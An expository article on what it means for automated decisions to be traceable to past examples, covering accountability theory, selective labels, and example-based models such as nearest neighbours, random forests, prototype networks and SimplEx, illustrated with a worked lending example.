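# What it means for an automated decision to be traceable to past examples

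## Accountability, explanation and four kinds of traceability

An automated decision is traceable to past examples when somebody can link it to identifiable cases in the data behind the system, such as particular earlier borrowers, patients or defendants. Many important decisions now rely on such data. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes how doctors use estimated health risks to choose treatments, banks use the estimated risk of default to grant or refuse loans, colleges consider the chance that a student will drop out, and judges consider the chance that a defendant will reoffend. Increasingly, these estimates come from statistical software that has learned from earlier people's records. The result is often a black box, a model whose users cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Someone who receives an unfavorable decision may find actual past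 cases more useful than a description of the software.

How far an automated decision can be traced to a past example depends on the link between them. A bank may only have a file on an earlier borrower, or its software may have compared the new applicant with that borrower alone. "Traceable" covers both situations and at least two more.

### Five past loans and a new applicant

Suppose a lender has made five loans and knows how each of them ended. A sixth person, N, now applies.

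| Applicant | Income (thousands) | Missed payments | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | repaid |
| B | 30 | 1 | repaid |
| C | 26 | 3 | defaulted |
| D | 22 | 2 | defaulted |
| E | 35 | 2 | repaid |
| N | 26 | 2 | not yet known |

Each of the first five rows is a training example. Training turns these examples into a model, a rule that takes an income and a number of missed payments and returns a prediction. The last column holds the label, the answer the model should learn to give.

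A very crude way to train is to set a cut-off halfway between the highest income among those who defaulted (C, with 26) and the lowest among those who repaid (B, with 30), which gives 28. The lender grants a loan to anyone whose income is at least 28. N's income is lower, so the lender refuses N. The cut-off is all that training has kept from the five people, so the lender could destroy their files without affecting the next decision.

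Another crude model keeps the rows and looks for the past applicant nearest to N. If one missed payment counts as much as one thousand of income, the nearest is C, who had the same income as N and one more missed payment. C defaulted, so the lender again refuses N, but the two models' decisions relate to C in quite different ways.

With two columns, "nearest" is easy to picture. Real applicants have hundreds of fields, or a history whose length varies from person to person, and distances between the raw data then mean little. A neural network, a model built from layers of simple calculations whose strengths are adjusted during training, avoids this problem by turning each input into a list of numbers on its way to the output. Those numbers can serve as coordinates in the network's representation space, where two applicants lie close together if the network processes them similarly, even if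 their raw data look different. Applicants who are close in this space may not seem similar to a loan officer.

### Who answers to whom

The lender has refused N, who needs more than a reason for the refusal to hold anyone accountable. Most research on accountable algorithms takes its definition of accountability from Bovens's 2007 article on European government, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. For Bovens, accountability connects two parties, which he calls the actor and the forum. The actor has to explain what it did and defend it, the forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and consequences may follow for the actor. The actor can be an official or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, auditor, parliament, professional body or journalist.

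Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires possible consequences. Some think reporting, justification and debate are enough. Bovens agrees with those who say that being held to account differs from merely providing information because a sanction is possible, even if none is imposed. But he replaces "sanction" with "consequences" so that accountability to ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone, still counts.

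In the case of N's refusal, it is unclear who the actor in this definition is. One manager ordered the scoring system, a developer chose the cut-off, an outside firm may have sold the data and a clerk pressed the button. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. One common answer is to hold the organisation responsible as a single body, and courts often do so because they then don't have to work out each person's share of the responsibility. People cannot hold an AI system itself directly accountable for its results, as Leslie and Briggs (2021) point out in *Explaining Decisions Made With AI*, a workbook based on British official guidance.

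Later work keeps the basic relation and adds to it. *LAAF* (2026), a proposal for applications built on language models, treats the standards of judgement as a separate element and holds that there is no accountability if any element is missing. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) examines people who demand an account from below, without official standing as a forum. The firms and agencies they challenge may comply, deflect the demand or refuse it. N is in that position when writing a letter of complaint, unless a law or procedure obliges the lender to reply.

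Transparency is not enough for accountability under this definition. A lender could publish the cut-off, the five rows and its source code, and nobody in particular might ever examine them. Bovens treats transparency only as a prerequisite, because it can supply a forum with information.

Explanation comes closer to accountability, since an accountable actor must explain its decisions, but an explanation can be given when nobody is obliged to listen to the answer. Leslie and Briggs separate six types of explanation, three of which matter most for N. A rationale explanation gives the reasons for the result, a data explanation covers what data went into the decision and how, and a responsibility explanation names the people involved and whom to contact for a human review. "Your income is below 28" is a rationale explanation that is true and easy to follow, but it leaves N with nobody to argue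 with. An example-based explanation, which shows training examples instead of listing the weight of each input, would show C's row to N, who would still have nobody to argue with.

### Reviewing the whole process

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) applies Bovens's accountability relation to decisions that involve machine learning, and works out what records that relation would need. Its model is English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. The judge generally examines how the official reached the decision, rather than whether the outcome was right. The judge checks whether the official considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, avoided even the appearance of bias, and did not hand the whole decision to someone else. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, yet courts have still been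 able to review decisions of life and death.

Cobbe and colleagues borrow the approach but do not propose to impose the legal standards on private firms. They divide an automated decision into four stages. Commissioning covers defining the problem, assessing likely effects and buying outside products. Model building runs from data collection to testing. The third stage is decision-making and its consequences, and the fourth is investigation. At each stage, the people in charge work out who may later owe an account to whom. The records they keep should be relevant to that relationship, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to those who will receive them. Keeping everything can hide as much as withholding records does, and it exposes the people whose data the records contain.

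This is a framework for deciding what to write down, and it includes no new technical tool. Its main claim is that problems with a decision often start outside the model, in the purpose someone chose for it or in a careless assumption. The loan example supports this, since the cut-off of 28 follows correctly from the table. A reviewer would want to know why the lender thought five loans were enough, why the rule ignores missed payments, and whether an officer could overrule it, but neither the cut-off nor C's file contains the answers.

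*An Interactionist View of Accountability* stresses that accountability mostly comes after the event. The lender must therefore be able to reconstruct the refusal months later, when a newer model may be in use.

### A narrower use of the word

Some computer scientists mean much less by accountability. In *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Hüyük and colleagues (2023) use it to mean the existence of "a supportive basis for decision-making". In their medical example, a doctor who proposes risky radiotherapy should be able to point to earlier patients in a similar condition who had the same treatment and did well. Their system, the Accountable Offline Controller, estimates the value of each possible action from a weighted mix of recorded cases. In their comparison of methods, they also count looking up the nearest past case as accountable, but not using a network that has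 learned to copy past actions.

Accountability here is a property of an algorithm and does not require anyone to answer to anyone else. The controller would still be accountable in a hospital with no regulator or complaints procedure. A physician who follows a black box and must defend the prescription before a disciplinary tribunal is accountable in Bovens's sense, but lacks the kind of supportive basis that Sun and colleagues require.

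The narrower property is still worth having. A doctor who can point to the earlier patients can use them to justify the treatment, and the tribunal can check whether those patients were similar and whether they recovered. But the property only supplies material for an account, so "traceability" is the better name for it.

International policy makes the same connection. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of an intergovernmental set of AI principles, calls on developers and operators of AI systems to ensure that datasets, processes and decisions are traceable, so that others can analyse the outputs and get answers to their inquiries. The provision came under robustness and security, as Digital Policy Alert notes, until the OECD moved it to accountability in the 2024 revision.

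### Four kinds of link

*From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes an international software standard that defines traceability as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between two or more things, such as a requirement and the part of the system that meets it. The definition does not specify the kind of relationship. The paper adds that a record of how things relate does not show whether any of them is justified. Four relationships between decisions and past examples need separate names.

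A record link exists when documents or logs connect the decision to the examples. For instance, the lender can show that version 3 of its model, trained on the files of A to E, refused N on a certain date. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes traceability in a similar way, as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) divides such records into two kinds. Some come from the running system, such as a log of inputs and results. Others are about the system, such as records of its training data, test criteria or risk assessment. Provenance systems, which track the recorded history of data from source to use, are designed to join the two kinds.

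A decision can have a record link to a past example without the other three kinds of traceability. Under the cut-off rule, for example, the lender has applicant A's file and can prove that it was used in training. But the rule uses the number 28, not A's file, to refuse N. The cut-off would still be 28 without A, and A's excellent record doesn't oblige anyone to do anything about N.

With a computation link, the system computes its output from particular, identifiable examples. The nearest-case rule has such a link to C because it finds C's row, reads "defaulted" and refuses N. Deleting C would not change the result, because D would then be nearest and D also defaulted. The link can also exist without a record, if the program runs and nobody logs which row it used.

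An influence link concerns how an output would change if someone removed or reweighted a training example and retrained the model. Under the cut-off rule, removing C makes D's 22 the highest income among the defaulters. The cut-off falls to 26, which N's income just reaches, so the lender grants the loan. C therefore determines the outcome of N's case, even though applying the rule to N doesn't involve looking up C. Removing B raises the cut-off to 30.5 and N is still refused, so B influences the model but not this decision. All this would remain true if the lender had destroyed C's file, although nobody could then check it.

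The last kind is the precedent link, where a past case obliges the decision-maker to reach the same result. The obligation comes from a rule that people adopt, for instance that the lender will refuse anyone who looks no better than a past defaulter on any relevant fact. No default in the table obliges the lender to refuse N, because C had missed more payments and D earned less, so each was a stronger case for refusal than N is. An applicant with an income of 20 and three missed payments would look worse than D on both counts, so D's case would oblige the lender to refuse.

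That obligation does not depend on the software. The cut-off rule would refuse the same applicant without looking up D, and retraining without D would leave the cut-off at 28. Even if the lender removed D from its precedents, C would require the same refusal, because C was refused with a higher income than the applicant and as many missed payments. Precedent is harder to separate from record than from the other kinds of traceability. If no trace of C or D remains, the lender may still be bound in principle, but no applicant or auditor could hold it to the obligation.

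### What a past example records

The precedent rule just described treats a default as a reason to refuse. Lawyers usually use "precedent" to mean an earlier decision. All five past applicants must have received loans, since each either repaid or defaulted. The lender approved C, who had the same income as N and a worse payment history, and D, who earned less than N and had missed as many payments. If the lender must treat like cases alike, both decisions oblige it to approve N, even though the outcomes of those two loans are the best evidence for turning N down.

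So it matters whether a training example records what somebody decided or what happened afterwards. A model that learns from decisions reproduces the habits of the people who made them, including their mistakes and prejudices, while one that learns from outcomes predicts events. Sun and colleagues do both under one heading. Their argument from radiotherapy rests on patients who recovered. Their test on real hospital data uses records from more than 6,000 patients on a general ward. In that test, the model imitates the clinicians' choices about oxygen therapy, and they score it by how often it agrees with those choices. High agreement shows that the model acts like the clinicians, but not that the patients did well.

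The two sorts of example can be hard to tell apart. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of recommendations on documenting medical data, lists several sources of labels. A raised troponin level in the blood, a sign of a heart attack, is a measurement, whereas the reading of a scan is an expert's judgement. Sometimes an analyst uses the cost of a patient's care to stand in for how much care the patient needed. *Artificial or intelligent?* notes that there is no agreement in medical student selection on what a good doctor is, and researchers have often resorted to supervisors' ratings as the outcome, although each rating is somebody's opinion.

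### The applicants who left no outcome

A lender has a decision for every applicant, but it learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it occurs wherever an earlier decision determines which outcomes can be observed. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists diagnostic testing, child welfare, hiring and policing as examples, alongside credit.

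*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a problem D'Amour encountered as a student, when he advised a company that wanted to automate small loans. Human loan officers had made all the past decisions. When the model rejected a loan the officers had approved, he could check whether the borrower had repaid. He could not check the loans that the model would have approved but the officers had refused, because those loans were never made.

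A recent result by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which D’Amour explains, puts a size on the ignorance. Set the cost of lending to a defaulter at 1, and let ℓ be the cost of refusing someone who would have repaid. In the simplest case, with one group of officers and no further information about the applicants, the comparison between officers and model is uncertain by

(1 + ℓ) × Pr(officers refuse, model accepts).

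Suppose the officers refused 30% of applicants, the model would have accepted a third of those (10% of all applicants), and both kinds of error count equally. The range is then 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 wide, running from the case where everyone in that 10% would have defaulted to the case where everyone would have repaid. Further analysis of the same records can't narrow it without extra assumptions.

Lenders who ignore the gap can badly misjudge their own models. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) simulated a lender that tests its scoring model only on people it had accepted. The test predicted that about 1.4% of newly accepted loans would go bad, but the true figure among fresh applicants was about 21%. The simulation assumed a population in which only 30% were good risks, far worse than most lenders face, so the size of the error will not carry over to an ordinary bank,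 though its direction should.

Guessing the missing labels has limited benefit. On data from a real lender, Kozodoi and colleagues marked every refused applicant as a defaulter, which made the model much worse. The chance that it would rank a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer fell from about 0.80, with the refused applicants left out, to 0.67; random guessing would give 0.5. Their own, more careful method reached 0.82, and they describe the potential of such methods as modest. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes instead filling gaps with expert decisions where the experts are consistent. That may well be sensible, but an example completed this way records a decision rather than an outcome, and anyone who later cites it should know that.

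Every past borrower whom the lender can cite as evidence about default is therefore someone it once accepted. D'Amour notes that the two possible errors also affect different people. The lender loses money on a bad loan and can see the loss in its accounts, while a wrong refusal mainly harms the applicant and leaves no sign in the data. If the lender once turned away a person exactly like N who would have repaid, no row records the repayment and none of the four links can lead to it. The direct remedy is to lend to some applicants regardless of their score. *Fighting Sampling Bias* uses real data from a lender that had done this by approving a sample of loans at random. Few other researchers on credit scoring have had such a sample to work with.

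## Models that decide by comparison with stored examples

Several quite different models give their decisions a computation link to past cases, and they all use the same formula. Let y stand for a past applicant's outcome, 1 for someone who repaid and 0 for someone who defaulted. With n past applicants, the prediction for a new applicant x is

prediction(x) = w₁(x)·y₁ + w₂(x)·y₂ + … + wₙ(x)·yₙ

The weight wᵢ(x) expresses how similar past applicant i is to x. If no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1, the prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes, which the lender can read as an estimated chance of repayment. Suppose the lender grants a loan if that chance is above one half. It can then cite the past applicants with a weight above zero and quantify how much each one counted.

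The formula does not specify where the weights come from. A person can set them with a simple rule, or a computer can learn them from the data, and this choice greatly affects how much a citation explains.

### Neighbours and distances

The simplest rule picks the k past applicants closest to the new one, giving each a weight of 1/k and everyone else 0 (*Is Supervised Learning Really That Different from Unsupervised?*, 2025). The nearest-case rule that picked out C used k = 1 and counted a difference of one missed payment as much as a difference of one thousand in income.

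A lender may think a missed payment matters more than that. Dividing income by ten before measuring makes one missed payment count as much as a difference of ten thousand in income. B's income then differs from N's by 0.4 and B's missed payments by 1, so the straight-line distance is √(0.4² + 1²) = 1.08. D, at 0.40, is now closer to N than C is, at 1.00.

| Past applicant | y | Distance from N | Weight, k = 1 | Weight, k = 3 | Weight, k = 5 | Kernel weight, width 1 | Kernel weight, width 2 |
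|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| E | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| B | 1 | 1.08 | 0 | 0 | 1/5 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| A | 1 | 2.44 | 0 | 0 | 1/5 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Estimated chance that N repays | | | 0 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

With one neighbour the lender refuses N, because D defaulted. With three it refuses again, because only E repaid. With five it approves, because three repaid. With two or four, the neighbours split evenly, and the lender would need another rule to break the tie.

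The last two columns come from kernel averaging, which gives every past applicant a weight that decreases with distance. A common choice makes the weight proportional to exp(−d²/2h²), where d is the distance and h, the width, controls how quickly the weight decreases. N gets no loan at a width of 1 but gets one at a width of 2, because the more distant applicants then have more weight.

So somebody's choice of k or h determines the decision on N, and the cited examples do not show this. The lender could truthfully write to N that the most similar past applicant, D, defaulted, but N would not learn that all five files together support a loan.

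Whoever sets the scale also determines whether the letter mentions C or D. In this table, if the lender uses one or three neighbours, no change of scale reverses the decision against N, because C and D are always among the three nearest and one of them is always the nearest. Under kernel averaging, the scale can change the decision. At a width of 1, dividing income by a hundred, so that it hardly counts, raises the estimate from 0.46 to 0.52. To discover any of this, N would have to redo the calculation with other settings, which requires the whole table, not just the cited rows.

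A sensible way to choose k is to try several values on loans held back from training and keep the one that predicts best. Someone must still decide what counts as predicting well, and five loans are far too few for such a test.

When the distance rule is set by hand, nearest neighbours and kernel averaging calculate a decision entirely from weighted examples. Anyone who has the examples, the distance rule and the number of neighbours (k) or kernel bandwidth (h) can redo the calculation on paper. If the distances come from a neural network's representation space, the weighted sum is only the last step, because the network has already determined which cases are close to each other.

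### Random forests

A random forest is a collection of decision trees, often several hundred. Each tree sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions about the columns until they reach a leaf, the end of a branch. The tree predicts the average outcome of the training examples in that leaf, and the forest averages the predictions of its trees.

This fits the formula exactly, though it doesn't look like a comparison with stored examples. Suppose a forest has two trees. The first splits applicants at an income of 28, which puts N in a leaf with C and D, who get a weight of 1/2 each. The second separates applicants with fewer than two missed payments from the rest, which puts N in a leaf with C, D and E, who get 1/3 each. Averaging the two trees gives C and D a weight of 5/12 each, E a weight of 1/6, and A and B a weight of 0. Of C, D and E, only E repaid, so the estimated chance of repayment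 is 1/6 and the lender refuses N.

Each tree in a real forest trains on a random draw from the data, in which a row may appear several times or not at all. Boström (2023), in *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions*, therefore counts how often each training example occurs in the new case's leaf, divides by the total in that leaf, and averages over the trees. Weighting the training examples this way reproduces the forest's output exactly. *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities* (2022) proves a similar identity for predictions on the training examples themselves, when each example's outcome is predicted only by trees that did not train on it. A lender could use this identity to check which training examples would have determined the forest's predictions for its own past borrowers.

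*Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) extends the idea to a wide class of methods that combine trees, including boosting, which adds trees in sequence to correct earlier errors. It treats them all as nearest-neighbour methods that learn their distances from the training data.

When a model learns its distances, examples it does not cite can still affect its decision. With nearest neighbours and a hand-set scale, a past applicant's outcome enters the calculation only when the model averages. In a forest, it also helps to decide where the trees divide the data, and therefore which applicants share a leaf. *Why do Random Forests Work?* (2024) makes the general point that trees' weights depend on the training outcomes. In the first tree, which uses the lender's earlier cut-off of 28, B has no weight in N's result. But if B had defaulted, the same halfway rule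 would have put the cut-off at 32.5, B would have shared N's leaf, and the weights of C and D in that tree would have fallen from a half each to a third. The cited examples therefore show only the last step of a forest's computation.

A second oddity is that, as *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization* (2023) notes, the weights stay constant within a leaf. If N earned 20 or 27 instead of 26, the weights that the two trees give to C, D and E would not change. So equal weights for C and D don't mean that the two resemble N equally closely.

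A forest's prediction can also depend on more examples than anyone would read through. Boström counted them on a set of 4,200 chemical compounds. A forest of 100 trees that sorted the compounds into two classes used about 570 training examples for each prediction. With 1,500 trees it used about 2,050, and its accuracy hardly changed. On 70,000 images of handwritten digits, a forest of 500 trees used an average of 5,847 examples per prediction.

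For the digits, the ten examples with the largest weights carried about 5% of the total weight, so showing a user just those ten would leave out most of the basis for the prediction. Boström instead changes the model to predict from the top ten alone, with their weights scaled up to add to 1. This version got 97.4% of the digits right, slightly more than the full forest's 97.2%, while a version that used a single example got 86.1%. The ten examples make up the entire final sum in the trimmed forest, but the trees that selected them still depend on the rest of the data.

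### Prototype networks

Photographs and scans have to be compared in a representation space, because two pictures of the same bird can differ in almost every pixel. A prototype network learns such a space and a limited set of prototypes within it, then compares new images with those prototypes. The best-known design is ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2018). They trained it to recognise 200 bird species, with ten prototypes for each.

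ProtoPNet first passes a photograph through a convolutional network, a kind of neural network designed for images. The output is a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds between 128 and 512 numbers that describe roughly one part of the picture, and those numbers are the part's coordinates in the representation space. A prototype is a point in the same space. The model measures the squared distance d² between each prototype and each of the 49 cells, and turns it into a similarity score:

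similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 1 gives a score of about 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Each prototype contributes only the score from its best-matching cell, which measures how strongly the prototype's part is present anywhere in the picture.

In the last step, the model computes a weighted sum of these scores for each species. For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, a prototype of that species' head scored 6.5 and a prototype of its wing scored 4.4. The weighted sum of all the scores was higher for the red-bellied woodpecker than for any other species. This sum uses a learned weight for each prototype and species where the earlier formula used a y, so it is not an average of past outcomes. A further calculation turns the totals into probabilities.

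Training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. Its objective penalises wrong answers, images with no part close to a prototype of their own species, and images with any part close to a prototype of another species. The weights of the last layer stay fixed during this stage, at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and any other species.

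At the end of this stage, the prototypes are useful points that need not coincide with any part of a training image. The second stage, projection, moves each prototype onto the nearest patch of a training image of the same species. The prototype then has the same coordinates as that patch, so the model's decisions can be traced to identifiable photographs. Chen and colleagues prove that projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a little and the predicted species scored far enough above the others.

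The third stage adjusts the last layer's weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero, so the model relies less on reasoning of the form "this is a sparrow because it isn't a woodpecker". On cropped bird photographs, the finished models' accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below to 2.9 points above that of the same networks without prototypes.

Chen and colleagues contrast this with searching an ordinary trained network for the images that activate it most strongly. Those images play no part in classifying a new picture, so they may misrepresent how the network reached its answer. ProtoPNet reaches its answer only by comparing the picture with its prototypes. But this comparison is the last step, as in a forest. The distances depend on convolutional layers trained on every image in the data, including those that supplied no prototype.

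### What the network treats as similar

The explanation "this looks like that" works only if the network's measure of similarity matches the viewer's judgment. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) used three ProtoPNets trained on the same bird data to test whether what the networks score as similar also looks similar to people, and vice versa.

In one experiment, researchers took a photograph that the model classified correctly and in which it matched a head prototype to the bird's head. They then searched for a change to the pixels, too small for people to notice, that would move the match elsewhere. After the change, the model still named the right species but matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than before. Two patches can therefore be close together in the representation space without looking alike to a person.

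In the second experiment, the researchers picked half of the species at random and saved their training photographs with heavy JPEG compression, which shrinks image files but leaves faint traces. When they gave the trained models a compressed test photograph of one of these species, the prototypes matched sensibly and scored highly. With the uncompressed version, which looks almost identical, the scores were far lower. The models had learned to use the compression traces, but their explanations pointed to parts of birds.

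The compression result matters more in practice because it could arise by accident. A hospital might collect most of its images of a disease from one clinic whose scanner or software leaves a distinctive mark on them. Doctors would see a highlighted region next to a similar-looking region from an earlier patient, but could not tell that the match depended on the scanner. Hoffmann and colleagues worked only with birds, where people easily notice an absurd match, and they warn that a flaw would be harder to spot in medical images. They describe the paper as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. Training on altered images made the models more robust but somewhat less accurate.

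Later designs have narrowed the gap without closing it, according to Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 53 papers on such models in *This looks like what?* A single patch does not show whether a match is based on colour, shape or texture, so the ProtoConcepts system shows several training patches for each prototype. This helps, but the viewer still has to guess what the patches have in common. LucidPPN separates colour from shape and texture, and can report how much colour contributed. PIP-Net is trained differently, so that its prototypes correspond more closely to what people would call the same thing, but the prototypes still have no names. In one of the survey's illustrations, from work by Kim and colleagues, a model gives similarity scores of 0.96 to 0.99 to pairs of patches that may not look at all alike to people.

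*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), an early attempt to explain the matches, adds an explanation of each prototype after ProtoPNet is trained. Elhadri and colleagues see promise in changing one property of a picture, such as its colour, and checking whether the prototype still responds, which tests the model itself. A language model that describes the two patches might mention orange feathers even when they had nothing to do with the match.

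Prototypes have two further weaknesses as citations of past cases. Training involves chance, and Elhadri and colleagues report that repeated runs on the same data produce different prototypes. A hospital that retrained its model could therefore cite different earlier patients for the same diagnosis. Prototypes also tend to converge on the single most telling region of the image, according to *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026), and adding penalties during training is not enough to prevent this. If all ten prototypes for a bird species show its beak, citing all ten adds little to citing one. The paper proposes changing the geometry of the representation space.

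### When the cited prototypes do not settle the decision

Even if people and the network agreed about similarity, showing the best-matching prototypes might not explain the result. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with an imaginary model that uses five prototypes to tell emperor penguins from royal penguins.

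| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score, first picture | Score, second picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For the first picture, the weighted sums are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the model answers "royal". The best match is the royal beak, with a score of 8. In the second picture, the royal beak is again the best match, with the same score, but the emperor's features are also strong. The sums are 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the model answers "emperor". An explanation that shows only the best match would cite the royal beak for both answers.

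They then measured how many prototypes an explanation needs before no possible scores for the remaining prototypes could change the answer. They trained ProtoPNets on seven sets of images and added prototypes in order of their scores until the answer was certain. Handwritten digits needed about 9 on average, and the other six sets all needed more than ten, including 25 for cars, 78 for pets and 239 for birds. They conclude that nearly all the usual ProtoPNet explanations are misleading in this sense. The standard is strict because it allows for combinations of scores that may never occur in a real image. Even so, it is a mistake to read "because of this beak" as a sufficient reason.

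Pictures that the model got wrong needed longer explanations. For flowers, wrong answers needed an average of 526 prototypes, and correct answers needed 194. A very long explanation might therefore be a sign that the answer is unreliable.

The number of prototypes needed depends considerably on the design of the last layer. *Beyond L₂*, a follow-up by Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), extended the method to networks that measure similarity by the angle between two points or by probability. On pictures of birds, PIP-Net needed only 18 prototypes on average, with wide variation between pictures, while ProtoPNet needed 314. PIP-Net's last layer has no negative weights and connects each class to few prototypes, so the uncited prototypes are less likely to overturn the result.

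### Medical versions

Many of these models have been built for medicine, perhaps because doctors already compare patients with earlier ones. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) lists uses in detecting Alzheimer's disease on brain scans, reading chest X-rays and identifying breast cancer. *ProtoSSL* (2026) cites versions for heart tracings, mammograms and very large microscope images, as well as a study of clinicians who used an interpretable model to classify brain-wave patterns.

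Prototypes can help people spot a model's faults. Elhadri and colleagues describe a PIP-Net that had learned some sensible prototypes of benign and malignant skin lesions, but also prototypes of coloured patches that appeared only in the pictures of benign ones. A doctor who saw such a patch given as the reason for a benign result would know at once that something was wrong, while a probability alone would not have revealed the fault. Another system in the survey, ProtoPDebug, lets users flag prototypes like this and retrains the model to avoid them. This works only for faults people can see, so it would not have helped with the JPEG traces.

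Localisation is harder in medical images than in pictures of birds. The grid cell that matches a prototype does not always correspond to the highlighted area of the picture, and Elhadri and colleagues report that models have difficulty finding the relevant region in medical images. *ProtoMedX* (2025), a model of bone health, avoids highlighting the wrong area by using whole images as prototypes, which it combines with clinical data. However, matching a case to an earlier patient's whole scan does not show which part of that scan mattered.

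The similarity scores need translating for doctors. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026), on images of the digestive tract, turns them into words ranging from "low" to "high". For each prototype, it sorts the scores of the training patches into groups and attaches a word to each group. The words are easier to read than a number like 6.5, but they don't show what the similarity depends on. A "high" similarity is high compared with the patches in the training data. The underlying score also divides the distance to one prototype by the sum of the distances to all of them, so adding a prototype can change how similar a patient appears to be to an existing one.

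Records in rows and columns, like the lender's, have received much less attention. *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (2026) found no comparable design for tabular medical records in the literature and aims to provide one. Adapting the idea is awkward because a photograph has natural parts, such as a beak or a wing, while a table's columns can be in any order. For N, a part might be income alone, missed payments alone, or the two together. N would exactly match C on income, D and E on missed payments, and none of the five on both together.

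## Decisions composed from a small set of past cases

No past applicant had both N's income and N's payment record, but a weighted average of two of them, D and E, matches both. D and E each missed two payments, as N did. D earned 22 and E earned 35, so weights of 9/13 on D and 4/13 on E give N's income of 26. D defaulted and E repaid, so counting default as 0 and repayment as 1, the same weights give about 0.69 × 0 + 0.31 × 1 = 0.31. If the lender takes this as N's chance of repaying, it refuses the loan and can show the entire calculation using only D and E.

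In general, the lender looks for weights that rebuild the new case x from stored cases x₁ to xₘ:

x = w₁·x₁ + … + wₘ·xₘ

As before, the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and the prediction is the weighted average of the cases' outcomes. A nearest-neighbour rule chooses cases that are each close to N, whereas here the combination has to match N. E is included even though E earned much more than N, because E balances D.

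Some applicants can't be expressed as a mixture of the five. For example, someone with an income of 20 and three missed payments can't be, because none of the five earned less than 22. If one missed payment counts as much as one thousand of income, the nearest mixture is D alone, at a distance of √(2² + 1²) = 2.24. This distance, called the residual, measures how far the lender is extrapolating beyond its past applicants.

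Other applicants, including N, can be rebuilt in several ways. Mixing B, C and D equally also gives an income of 26 and two missed payments, with an estimated chance of repayment of 0.33. A mixture of 2/13 of A, 4/13 of C and 7/13 of D gives the same income and missed payments, with an estimate of 0.15. No exact mixture of the five gives an estimate above 0.33, so the lender refuses N whichever one it uses, but its letter could cite quite different people.

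### Explaining a finished network

Mixing raw columns works badly with most models, because a model's output for a mixture of cases usually differs from the same mixture of its outputs for each case. Under the lender's cut-off of 28, D would be refused and A accepted. Someone halfway between them earns 31 and would also be accepted, but averaging D's refusal (0) and A's acceptance (1) gives 0.5.

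Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, get round this by mixing inside the network. Their method, SimplEx, uses the representation space formed by the last layer before the output. From there the network computes its output as a weighted sum, and for a weighted sum the answer for a mixture does equal the mixture of the answers. (If the network predicts classes, this holds for its scores before it converts them to probabilities.)

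The user of SimplEx picks a set of known cases, called the corpus, and runs them through the network to get their coordinates. SimplEx then searches for the weights that bring a mixture of the corpus as close as possible to the new case. Whatever distance remains is the residual r, and it limits the error in the output:

|output for the new case − mixture of outputs for the corpus cases| ≤ L × r

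Here L is the most the output can change when a point in the representation space moves by one unit. If the residual is zero, the mixture reproduces the network's output exactly.

Crabbé and colleagues tested this on a network that predicts whether American men with prostate cancer will die of it. With a corpus of 100 patients, mixtures of about five patients reproduced the network's outputs almost perfectly. Averages of the nearest patients did worse, and adding more neighbours eventually made them even worse. The test measures how closely the mixtures match the network's outputs, and the network was right for only about 85% of patients.

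A doctor can build the corpus from patients she remembers, including some who were not in the training data. The explanation shows which of these patients lie around the new one in the network's internal representation. It is not a computation link, even if she chooses training examples, because SimplEx starts after the network has produced its answer.

That can still expose a bad prediction. Crabbé and colleagues gave the network trained on American patients a mixed group of 100 Americans and 100 Britons. The British patients were generally older and at earlier stages of the disease. Sorting the group by residual against an American corpus picked out the Britons more reliably than the nearest-neighbour methods did. However, SimplEx had no clear advantage in a similar test with letters and digits.

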